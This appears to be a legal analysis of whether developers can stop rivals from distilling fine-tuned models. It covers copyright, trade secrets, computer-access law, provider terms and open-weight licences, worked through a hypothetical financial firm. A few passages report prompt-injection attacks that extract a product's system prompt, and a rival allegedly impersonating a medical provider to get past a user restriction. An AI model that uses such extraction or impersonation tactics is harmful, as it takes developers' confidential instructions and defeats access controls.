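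Most of this applies equally to a lab that trains on Claude's answers. The lab also copies text to learn patterns, and its model can compete with Claude without repeating Claude's sentences. The Department of Justice warns that compulsory licence fees would leave the market to the largest technology companies, which is similar to Sokhansanj's objection to property rights in outputs.

The government has a partial answer. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "legitimate and useful" but object to how Chinese companies did it. Fair use is also only a defence to copyright infringement, so it doesn't excuse a company for opening accounts under false names or breaking a contract. The Justice Department's statement is compatible with this distinction, because it treats collecting text, training on it and generating answers separately and defends only the training.

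The judge drew that distinction in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a ruling the department cites with approval, finding that training on books was fair use but building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic, an American lab, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

The two kinds of training also differ in purpose, because a language model does a different job from a newspaper, while a student model usually does the same job as its teacher. Legal Layer cites *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which a Delaware judge held in February 2025 that training a legal-research tool on a competitor's case summaries was not fair use. Ross has appealed. The comparison may not help a model developer much in court, because the developer would first need a copyright in the model's answers, but it weakens the claim that the two kinds of training are morally the same.

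These replies work for anyone who thinks the wrong lies in fraud or a broken promise, but they do not defend Kratsios's complaint that the campaigns exploited American expertise. If profiting from someone's costly work without paying is wrong in itself, the newspapers can make the same complaint about OpenAI. Klaassen's charge therefore undermines the government's free-riding argument but not its objection to fake accounts.

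Some people would remove the inconsistency, though they disagree about how. A commentary in the Washington Examiner urges sanctions and trade measures against Chinese distillation, and resists giving American companies blanket permission under fair use. By contrast, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, "would do nothing" about the Chinese companies and suggested "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

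### What the views mean for the financial firm

Suppose the financial firm's competitor signs up openly and saves 5,000 answers. On Sokhansanj's view, it has at most broken a contract. That changes if the firm notices and closes the account, and the competitor comes back under a false name. The firm's protection therefore depends largely on knowing who its customers are and cutting off the ones it doesn't want. The base developer is further from a remedy, because it would need its own claim if the competitor lied only to the firm.

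One of Sokhansanj's arguments applies less well to the firm than to a frontier lab, because the firm's analysts wrote the answers in its training data. If the product repeats one of those answers almost word for word, the firm has a better case for controlling that text because a human at the firm wrote it.

Under the fair-competition view, the firm would have no complaint against the competitor, but its own costs would be lower. Free to learn from any model, it could have had its analysts correct a frontier model's drafts instead of paying them to write every answer from scratch. Its rivals could do the same, and could also train on the outputs of the firm's product. This arrangement would probably hurt a firm that competes on its analysts' judgement, but would benefit one that mostly repackages another model's answers.

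Many firms will want protection from their rivals and freedom to learn from everyone else. Legal Layer advises developers to apply the same analysis to their own conduct as to a competitor's. A firm can consistently want both if it trains on another model's outputs only when that model's developer allows it, and forbids customers to train on its own. It has a much weaker case if it trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms and then complains that a rival did the same with its own product's outputs.

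### Where the three views part

The three views rest on different answers to questions that courts or evidence could help to settle:

- Does anyone own what the answers contain? The theft view needs some property right, and the fair-competition view depends on there being none in ordinary answers. Hidden reasoning and memorised training data are harder cases for both.
- When a customer breaks a ban on training, does the seller have only a contract claim, or does the breach also make the copying unlawful? And can the ban bind someone who never agreed to it?
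- How much of the product can a rival acquire from its answers, and how much would the rival have had anyway from the same base model? If the answers add little, the firm has lost little, whatever anyone calls it.
- How secure is the firm's own position? The base model's licence, or the way its developer obtained its training data, could weaken a claim that would otherwise be good.
- Who can actually refuse access? The improper-access view assumes that somebody can tell one customer from another, which is difficult when requests pass through a host or a reseller.
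- What would prove that a rival trained on the firm's answers, when two models built on the same base may behave alike without either having copied the other?

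## What property law protects in a fine-tuned model's outputs

The financial firm's competitor has saved 5,000 answers and is training on them. In the United States, copyright is probably the firm's weakest claim, although it is the natural one to try first because the answers are text and the competitor has copied them.

### Copyright and the human author

US copyright law protects original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture made by an AI system, which he listed as the only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Karim compares distillation with a student taking notes at a professor's public lectures, and argues that if nobody has a copyright in a model's outputs, a company that trains on them infringes no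 copyright.

The ruling left open how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had told the US Copyright Office that no human contributed anything. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone don't give people enough control over an output to make them its authors, even if they revise the prompt many times. People can own any of their writing that is still recognisable in the output, any creative changes they make to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. Courts don't have to follow the Office, but an American owner generally has to apply to it for registration before suing.

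In the financial product, the customer writes the question and the model generates the answer. The firm's analysts wrote the training examples but never saw the question, so they have less control over a particular answer than someone typing a prompt. An ordinary answer therefore probably has no copyright owner. The base model's developer has an even weaker claim to authorship, and may have given up any rights it had. Legal Layer notes that OpenAI assigns its rights in outputs to the user, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to sue that user for copying them.

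The firm would own more if its staff worked on the answers before customers saw them. If an analyst chooses twenty answers each week, rewrites them and arranges them into a report, the firm owns the rewriting and probably the selection. It could then bring a copyright claim against a competitor that copies the whole report, but not against one that takes raw answers from the live product. Editing those answers first would slow down a product that the firm sells for its speed.

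The firm would have a better argument in Britain. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a computer-generated text with no human author can still have copyright, which lasts fifty years and belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The firm could argue that it made these arrangements by tuning and running the product. *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006) supports this argument, since the judge treated the programmer of a video game, not the player, as the author of the images on screen. But the base developer could make the same argument about its own part. The rule may also not last, because the British government opened a consultation in December 2024 on whether to abolish it.

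Chinese courts look for human choices, with varied results. In 2019 a Shenzhen court protected a stock-market report produced by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, templates and style. The Beijing Internet Court protected an image in 2023 because its user had worked through a series of prompts and settings. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect a picture whose maker couldn't show enough creative input. The Dreamwriter case is the closest to the financial firm's, although a language model answering a stranger's question determines much more of the text than software filling in a market-report template.

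The firm has a copyright in answers that repeat an analyst's training text, because an employer normally owns what its employees write and keeps that right when a model reproduces the text. But copyright doesn't cover facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, and in *Lotus v. Borland* an appeals court refused to protect a spreadsheet program's menu commands because they were a method of operation. A competitor may therefore reuse a company's debt figures and the analyst's method of comparing debt with cash flow, as long as it doesn't copy the wording. A competitor that trains on saved answers copies the wording, at least into its training set, and would have to defend that copy as fair use.

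### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the best guide to how an American court would treat that defence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal-research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross, a start-up, wanted to train a search engine on Westlaw's content and asked for a licence. Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), and Ross bought training material that a third party had derived from the headnotes.

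That material was about 25,000 memos. Each paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's system therefore learned from the editors' wording and from their judgement about which passage answered which question.

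On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision against Ross. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She considered Westlaw's headnotes original because the editors had to decide which legal issue to cover, what to include and how to phrase it. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best". Ross had trained on the headnotes to sell the same kind of research to the same customers, and had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw.

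The firm's analysts summarize public company filings much as Westlaw's editors summarize public court opinions, so the ruling supports a copyright in the analysts' answers. It also means a rival can't excuse copying simply by keeping the copies inside the training process. But people wrote Westlaw's headnotes, and the competitor is mostly collecting model-written text.

The firm would therefore have to pick out the answers that came from its analysts, and the trial judge's method shows how it could. He examined 2,830 headnotes. Ross's own expert had said that the matching memo questions closely resembled these headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The judge compared all three texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes. The firm would have to compare the competitor's training set with its analysts' original answers and rule out the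 public filing as the source of each match. It would probably need a court order to see that training set. The firm might also find few matches if its product rarely recites its training data.

The case is less useful against a competitor that buys answers from a data vendor. On appeal, Ross didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so the judges didn't need to decide that point. Ross's system also returned passages from existing opinions rather than writing new text. A competitor with a language model could argue that its use is more transformative, though the court's objection to building a direct substitute would still count against it.

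Ross told the Third Circuit in October that it would ask the full court to rehear the case, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has since done so, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

Some of the ruling's critics think the court gave the headnotes too much protection. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to how the judges handled merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger could badly weaken the financial firm's claim, because there are few ways to write that a company's net debt rose by 12%. A court would probably find more to protect in a page of reasoning about why the debt matters.

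The same court had been more lenient about copying in April 2026, when it found in *ASTM v. UpCodes* that a website had probably made fair use of technical standards it republished word for word. The court reasoned that the standards were part of building codes and that the site's purpose was to inform people about the law. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, attributes the result to the standards body's failure to prove that it had lost business. The financial firm should therefore keep evidence of customers it lost to the copy.

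### What the firm can call secret

A trade secret doesn't need a human author. According to Mondaq, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute, covers information that is valuable, reasonably protected, not generally known and not easy for others to find out by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that a rival acquired the secret by "improper means". The Act defines that term to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy.

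A model's ordinary answers fail the secrecy requirement for trade secrets, because any customer can read them and can often pass them on. A confidentiality agreement with a few vetted customers would help, but a product sold to the public can't rely on that.

Legal Layer tries to avoid the problem by treating the model's learned behaviour, and the weights that encode it, as the trade secret. On this theory, the answers are only the means by which a rival extracts the secret. That fits the facts better, because the firm never gives its customers the weights. But a plaintiff has to describe its secret precisely enough for a court to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. The firm can claim only what its own tuning added, which it can't easily separate from what the base model's developer contributed.

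The firm's private training data is a much better candidate for trade-secret protection. The 5,000 questions and answers took about a year of one person's work, and no customer receives the set. Uploading it to a host needn't end its secrecy if the host has agreed to keep it confidential. But the product could recite answers from the set to customers who may owe the firm no duty of secrecy. If the firm knew of this leak and did nothing, it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures to keep the data secret.

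System prompts vary more in their value as secrets. Many contain ordinary instructions that a competitor could write in an afternoon, and these are worth little. One that sets out the firm's own method of judging credit risk could be worth a lot. Because the firm's staff wrote it, the firm may also have a copyright claim if a competitor pastes its wording into a rival product.

Users can craft questions that make a model reveal its prompt. Mayer Brown, another law firm, notes that the same method can extract confidential information from a system built to respond to requests. A court's view of whether such questioning is proper could largely decide a trade-secret case over the prompt. If it is proper, the prompt was readily ascertainable and never qualified as a secret. If it is improper, the prompt's owner may have both a secret and a claim.

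Hidden reasoning traces are also good candidates for protection, but the downstream developer may not be the one entitled to claim it. If the downstream developer uses a base developer's service that returns only a summary of the reasoning, it has never seen the full trace and did not decide to conceal it. The base developer then has the better claim, even though a rival sent its questions to the downstream developer's product. A downstream developer that runs downloaded weights on its own machines controls the traces and has to protect them itself.

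To enforce even a valid trade secret, a company needs evidence that its rival obtained it. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly taken to OpenAI. A California judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The financial firm would have a similar problem if its only evidence were that the competitor's product sounded like its own.

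### Compulife and the scale of the questioning

*Compulife v. Newman* is the best precedent for a developer whose model's outputs are publicly available one at a time. Compulife sold life-insurance quotes from its own database of premiums and offered individual quotes free on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in 2020 that no single quote was a trade secret, but that taking so many could still be misappropriation because together they made up a valuable part of the database.

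The judges reasoned that Compulife had permitted the public to look up as many quotes as a human could, and that a bot could look up far more. They compared the bot to the aerial photography in *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), where a court found it improper to photograph a half-built chemical plant from an aeroplane, although flying over the plant was legal. The 2020 Compulife ruling left the final decision to the trial court, which found the defendants liable. According to Legal Layer, the appeals court affirmed that finding in 2024.

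A frontier lab could use this reasoning against a campaign of several million exchanges, but the financial firm would find that harder. An employee who spent two minutes on each question could collect 5,000 answers by hand in about four working weeks, so the competitor may not have taken more than a human could. The firm would have a stronger case if the competitor ran a bot through dozens of accounts, particularly if it aimed the questions at reconstructing the training set.

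Distillation also differs from what Compulife's rivals did, because they were rebuilding a database record by record, whereas a distiller uses a model's answers to estimate how it behaves. Legal Layer, which favours the trade-secret claim, admits that a defendant could call this reverse engineering and that no court has tested the argument. Sokhansanj adds that Compulife had also accused its rivals of copying software code. He thinks the case marks the outer limit of trade-secret law and that distillation falls beyond it.

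The main obstacle to a trade secret claim over answers that a competitor obtained openly is that the law permits reverse engineering. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the US Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backwards to find out how someone made it, and treated it as fair. The Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means, but has no provision on whether it is still permitted when it breaches the seller's terms.

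The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive is more explicit. Article 3 allows anyone to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that its maker has made available to the public. The same applies to a product lawfully in someone's possession, if that person has no valid duty to limit what they learn. The financial firm would say that its terms impose such a duty on customers. The competitor would reply that anyone can buy access, so the rule for publicly available products applies, and that rule has no such condition. The directive's preamble favours the firm, because it says parties can exclude reverse engineering by contract, though national law can restrict such agreements.

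### A suit by an application company

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical, a Canadian rival in medical AI, could have answered some of these questions. In a complaint filed in Massachusetts in February 2025, OpenEvidence (2025) accused Pathway of dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which disguise malicious instructions as ordinary questions. Pathway allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

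OpenEvidence claimed theft of trade secrets and added claims under computer-fraud, contract and unfair-competition law, and under a copyright statute on bypassing technical protections. It sensibly focused mainly on attempts to make the product reveal how it worked, rather than on a customer saving ordinary medical answers. It also alleged the use of a false identity, which would count as misrepresentation under the trade-secret statute whether or not prompting is reverse engineering.

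In June 2025, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It called the complaint speculative and an attempt to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al* (2025). Doximity, a medical technology company that OpenEvidence was also suing, then bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October but kept the right to refile it, and planned to pursue the same allegations in its case against Doximity.

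*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that that case also ended in a settlement. OpenEvidence had already settled a similar suit against a third competitor, Veracity Health. The Pathway suit therefore produced no ruling on whether prompting a product to reveal its instructions is an improper way to learn a secret. A small developer can still learn from the complaint, in which OpenEvidence made several claims instead of relying only on trade secrets.

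### Breaking the terms and getting round a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The firm doesn't have to own any rights in the answers for the Act to apply, but a claim is harder to make if the competitor had a valid account.

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who used his own login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use that part of the database, whatever his reasons. Similarly, a competitor that opens an account in its own name and trains on the answers has misused information that it was allowed to see. The firm can sue it for breach of contract, but probably not under the Act.

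The result can be different when someone gets past a barrier. In *United States v. Cuomo*, which Sokhansanj cites, the defendants took protected records from a state website by entering other people's credentials. Anyone could visit the site, but the records were behind an authentication step. The appeals court upheld the convictions. A competitor that uses a stolen API key to reach the financial product looks much like these defendants.

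Banning a particular customer can also create a barrier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that Power had accessed Facebook without authorisation by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The decision predates *Van Buren* but is compatible with it, because Facebook had withdrawn Power's access entirely, not just limited how Power could use the information. The financial firm should therefore close a suspected copier's account and tell the copier in writing not to return, which would strengthen the firm's claim if the copier came back under another name.

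The case is less certain when a customer opens a first account under a false name. If anyone can sign up, a competitor that invents an employer has lied on a form but may not have bypassed a barrier that would have stopped it. The case is stronger if the firm checks identities and refuses its competitors, or if the customer used a proxy to get past a regional block.

A successful claim might not bring in much money. To sue on the usual ground, the firm has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The Act defines loss mainly as the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, plus revenue lost because a service was interrupted. Revenue lost when customers leave for a copied product doesn't easily fit that definition. But anyone who suffers a qualifying loss can sue, so the firm may have a claim even when its host owns the computers, and the host may have one too.

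### Patents and the EU database right

The financial firm could try to patent its method of training or checking a model, but a competitor that learns from the model's answers need not use the same method. The patent would also be difficult to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the US appeals court that specialises in patents refused protection for claims that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. Fine-tuning a standard model on accounting questions seems very similar. Patent applications also usually become public, so the firm could give away a trade secret by applying.

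The European Union has a separate right for databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting their contents. Makers can stop others from extracting a substantial part, even if the contents have no copyright. The analysts' collection of questions and answers may be a database, but the EU's top court held in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004) that money spent creating the data doesn't count, and much of the firm's spending went on writing new answers. The firm might do better by pointing to the cost of checking them. However, the competitor queries a model and doesn't extract the collection. The right also belongs mainly to makers based in the EU.

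EU copyright law gives the competitor a possible defence even when the product reproduces an analyst's text. Legal Layer explains that companies may copy lawfully accessible works for commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved its rights. The firm should therefore publish a machine-readable reservation.

### Which right covers what

The table sets out the position mainly under US law.

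| What the rival takes | Right that might apply | Who holds it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | Copyright | Probably nobody in the US; in Britain, perhaps the firm | Weak |
| Answers that repeat an analyst's text | Copyright | The firm | Good for distinctive wording, none for figures or methods |
| A mass of answers collected by bots | Trade secret in the learned behaviour | The firm for what its tuning added, the base developer for the rest | Untested; better if the rival used false accounts |
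| The private training data | Trade secret and copyright | The firm | Strong, if it can prove the taking |
| The system prompt | Trade secret and copyright | The firm | Moderate for an original method, weak for routine instructions |
| Hidden reasoning traces | Trade secret | Usually the base developer; the firm if it runs the model and hides them | Plausible but untested |
| The fine-tuned weights | Trade secret | The firm, even if its host stores them, where the contract gives it the rights | Strong, but output extraction doesn't take them |
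| The base weights | Trade secret | The base developer | Strong if unpublished, none if anyone can download them |
| Access after a ban, or with stolen credentials | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The firm or host, whichever suffers the loss | Good, but may recover little more than the cost of responding |
| A training or analysis method | Patent | Whoever patented it | Weak for routine fine-tuning |
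| A substantial part of a database | EU database right | A maker based in the EU | Weak against a rival that only queries the model |

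## What contracts and licences add

Even if nobody owns the answers, the financial firm can make its customers promise not to train on them. To sue on that promise, it has to show that the competitor agreed to it, broke it and caused a loss. It doesn't have to prove that a human wrote the answers or that they were secret. Sokhansanj accepts that distillation often breaches terms, but thinks the idea of theft would have no limits if every such breach counted as theft.

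But the firm can't write its terms however it likes, because it has already accepted those of whoever supplied the base model.

### What the providers' terms allow

The main providers let customers own what the models write. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 assigns OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any", to the customer. OpenAI's version for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, keeps that clause and the ban on competing models. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same assignment in the general agreement dated 1 January 2026. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, the customer also owns the outputs, but Anthropic assigns its rights only to customers that comply with the terms. Google promises not to claim ownership of generated content in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, effective 23 March 2026.

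This ownership is little use against outsiders, because the contract binds only the provider and its customer, and a provider can't transfer a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. OpenAI also warns that other users may receive similar outputs, which don't belong to the first customer.

Owning the outputs also doesn't free the customer to train on them. OpenAI forbids using them to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes exceptions for models that mainly sort or classify data and that the customer keeps in-house, and for models tuned on OpenAI's own service. Google has a similar ban. Anthropic's is wider, covering any "competing product or service" and unapproved reselling. Read literally, it could cover the financial firm's own product, because Anthropic sells a version of Claude for financial services. Anthropic probably doesn't intend that reading,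 since the same terms let customers use Claude in products for their own users, but a firm that depends on Claude should get Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

OpenAI also sells financial tools. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover ChatGPT for Financial Services. Suppose the firm tuned an OpenAI model and now wants to switch to a downloaded one because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. It can train the new model on its analysts' 5,000 answers, which were its own to begin with. If it adds the answers that its OpenAI-based product has given customers, it is probably training a competing model on OpenAI's outputs, which it can't do even though it owns those answers.

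Some restrictions also reach the firm's customers. OpenAI forbids the firm to "permit" its end users to break the ban, and holds it responsible for what they do through its product. The firm therefore couldn't sell a bank the right to train a competing model on the product's answers. Google makes developers who share generated content responsible for how the recipients use it. If the financial product looks up current news through Google Search, the firm must also stop its customers from training on those results or collecting them automatically.

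IPsoft sells AI software to businesses. Its terms, dated December 2024, forbid customers from using its outputs to train any separate AI model, competing or not, and refer them to the rules of its suppliers, such as Cohere.

Control of the tuned weights varies more. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI commits not to share a customer's fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, unlike Microsoft's terms, let customers download their tuned models and run them in their own environment.

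Renting a model through a host usually adds the host's terms to the developer's. A customer that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock accepts both Anthropic's licence and Amazon's terms, so it can't avoid Anthropic's ban by going through Amazon. Google Cloud treats generated output as the customer's data, but its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to use some unreleased products commercially or disclose the output to third parties. Google exempts a list of models on its agent platform. A firm that built on a preview product outside that list couldn't show the output to its own customers.

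### Open-weight licences

A firm that downloads its base model must still follow the model's licence, even though no provider monitors its traffic. Licence terms vary widely, sometimes between versions of the same model.

| Licence | Training another model on outputs | What the financial firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Allowed, but a model offered to others must have a name beginning with "Llama" | Display "Built with Llama" and name its tuned model in the same way |
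| Gemma 1 to 3 (Google's own terms) | Allowed, but a model trained to copy Gemma's performance becomes a "Model Derivative" under those terms | Write Google's use restrictions into its own customer agreement |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT licence, July 2025) | Allowed | Display "Kimi K2" if the product passes 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Apache 2.0 (2004), which Google uses for Gemma 4 | Allowed | Keep the notices and supply the licence if it distributes the weights |

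The original Llama 3 licence, published three months before the Llama 3.1 licence, had banned using outputs to improve any other large language model. A firm should therefore keep the licence that came with the exact version it downloaded, including for later Kimi models.

Google can define a derivative as it likes in an agreement with its licensees, but it needs a property right to bind anyone else, and it probably has none in Gemma's answers. Legal Layer nevertheless calls the older Gemma terms "viral". In its example, someone publishes a dataset of Gemma's answers under a permissive licence, which Google allows because raw outputs aren't derivatives. A stranger then trains a model on the dataset to replicate Gemma's performance. Legal Layer says the new model is instantly subject to Google's terms, but that can't be right if the stranger never accepted them. Google's definition of a derivative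 does matter to the financial firm, which accepted the terms when it downloaded Gemma 3.

A base licence can also limit which lawsuits the firm brings. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, a company loses its right to use Llama if it sues anyone on the ground that Llama or its outputs infringe the company's own rights. Suppose the firm and its competitor both build on Llama. If the firm sues for copyright infringement over answers from the competitor's product, it may lose the right to use Llama in its own product. Suing the competitor for breaking its promise not to train is safer, because the firm doesn't have to allege that any Llama output infringes its rights.

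Apache 2.0 leaves the firm the most freedom. The firm can keep its tuned weights private, sell access and forbid customers to train on the model's answers, but it can't stop a competitor from downloading the same base model.

### A rival signs up and passes the answers on

Suppose the firm's product runs on a model it fine-tuned through OpenAI. A competitor opens an account and accepts the firm's terms, which ban training on the product's answers. It saves 5,000 answers and gives them to a third company, which trains a product on them. The firm then loses two bank customers that each paid $150,000 a year.

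The firm can sue the competitor for breach of contract and claim the profit it lost on the two banks, but it has to show that they left because of the copied product. If the firm copied Anthropic's liability clause into its own terms, neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and total damages can't exceed what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A competitor on a $1,000-a-month subscription would then owe at most $12,000, and nothing for the lost banks. OpenAI's clause allows lost profits when a customer breaks the ban, and lifts the twelve-month cap for "willful misconduct", which would presumably include deliberate extraction.

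The firm has no contract with the third company. The closest claim it could bring is for interference with its contract with the competitor, which requires proof that the third company knew of the firm's terms and intended to cause the breach. The firm could win if the third company had commissioned the copying. Its case would be much weaker if the third company bought the answers afterwards, because the competitor would already have broken the contract. The firm's other option is a trade-secret claim, but it would have difficulty showing that the answers were secret.

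OpenAI can't sue the competitor under the agreement it made with the firm, because the competitor never signed it. If the competitor has its own OpenAI account, the competitor's agreement with OpenAI might apply, but the firm couldn't enforce it, because OpenAI's terms exclude rights for third parties.

OpenAI could, however, take action against the firm. A firm that banned training and closed the account promptly has a good argument that it never permitted the copying. But if its customer terms don't mention training, it may have broken its own agreement with OpenAI by failing to pass on the restriction. OpenAI could then suspend its service, and the firm, although the victim of the copying, would lose the product as well as the banks. If the host is a separate company, it would also hold the firm responsible, as its customer.

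None of these contracts binds the third company, which is normal for contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the leading American case in favour of enforcing such terms, the court remarked that a person who found the software on the street wouldn't be bound by its licence. Copyright would still limit what the finder could copy. Software licences routinely rely on this, because someone who rejects the licence has no right to copy the program. But copyright probably doesn't protect the financial firm's answers, so a company that finds them may be free to train on them.

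### When copyright law overrides a contract

A contract claim can fail even against someone who agreed to the contract. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts can also reject a state-law claim that conflicts with the aims of the Act.

In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the operator of a song lyrics website sued Google for breaching the site's terms, which forbade commercial copying. The operator didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. It had marked some of them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, and found the same pattern in Google's search results. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the contract claim because enforcing a promise not to copy the lyrics was in substance a copyright claim. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023.

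*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) concerned posts that Bright Data had collected from X and sold. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Judge William Alsup held that X could not use state law to control copying of the posts, because this would give X a private copyright system alongside the one Congress had made. He considered X's claims about access to its computers separately and found that X had not adequately pleaded them.

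The financial firm has the same weakness as both companies, since it wants to stop people copying text in which it has no copyright. But its customers sign up and pay, whereas anyone could read Genius's lyrics without an account. It also lets customers copy answers into their own reports and objects only to training a competing model. A court might decide that this restriction isn't equivalent to copyright, although training begins with making a copy.

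*ProCD* supports the firm. ProCD sold a database compiled from more than 3,000 telephone directories, and a buyer put the listings online for less. The listings were facts without copyright, but the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, restrains only the people who make it. Legal Layer adds *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), in which another appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering. The Second and Seventh Circuits disagree, so the result may depend on where the firm sues.

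### Lemley and Henderson's argument

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that many of the terms AI companies set may be unenforceable. They think copyright generally protects neither a model's weights nor its outputs, so there may be nothing to license. If a developer relies on contract law instead, decisions like *ML Genius* and *Bright Data* may defeat the claim. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to do worse in court than bans on harmful uses, and would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

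They also point out that customers had repeatedly broken these terms, yet no model developer had sought damages or a court order. Developers had only suspended accounts. OpenEvidence's later suit included a contract claim, but the settlement left the question open.

This argument is most serious for open-weight licences. A person who downloads an unofficial copy of Llama may never have accepted Meta's terms, and if the weights have no copyright, Meta has little else to enforce against them.

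An American court has already made a company pay heavily for using licensed software to build a competing product in breach of the licence. World Programming, a British company, licensed a learning edition of SAS Institute's statistics software on terms that banned reverse engineering. It studied how the software behaved and built a competing program that could run SAS customers' code. A jury set the damages at $26.4 million, which the trial judge tripled under a state law on deceptive practices. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit upheld awards for breach of contract and for fraud in obtaining the licence, without deciding whether copyright protected the software's functions.

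But World Programming won in England, where the courts applied an EU rule that voids contract terms preventing a lawful user from studying how a program works. It is unclear whether that rule covers a customer who queries a model hosted on someone else's computer.

California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, adds another uncertainty because it disfavours contracts that restrain trade. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that courts should judge restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. A small firm's ban on copying its product would probably pass that test, but a ban that every major AI company imposes on every customer is harder to defend.

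Henderson and Lemley are probably right that terms can't control outputs once they have passed from the customer to someone else. They are less convincing about a business that knowingly signs a promise, pays for access and then breaks that promise, as in the financial firm's case against its competitor.

### Clauses the firm can write for itself

Legal Layer offers a model clause that forbids customers to use the product's output to "train, fine-tune, distill" or otherwise improve any machine-learning model. The clause also bans automated access and shared or false credentials, and it defines any breach as a use of "improper means" to help with a later trade-secret claim. Legal Layer warns that a court may read such a clause narrowly, and that the clause is useless if the firm can't prove that the customer accepted it. The firm should therefore require each customer to actively agree, and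 record who agreed and which version they saw.

A narrower ban may be easier to enforce. Banks will want to quote answers in their own reports and perhaps train an internal tool to sort documents. If its base licence permits both uses, the firm loses little by allowing them. It can then limit the ban to models that reproduce or compete with its analysis.

The clause should also forbid customers from passing on answers in bulk or for training. This doesn't bind a third company, but it makes the handover itself a breach. If the firm tells the third company about the ban before that company receives the answers, the company will find it harder to claim ignorance. The firm should license its answers to customers instead of assigning ownership of them, as OpenAI does, and should end the licence when a customer breaks the terms.

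The contract should require customers to give their real identity and disclose whether they sell a competing product. The firm also needs an express right to suspend them on reasonable suspicion. Suspension is faster than a lawsuit, and it helps a computer-access claim if a suspended customer comes back.

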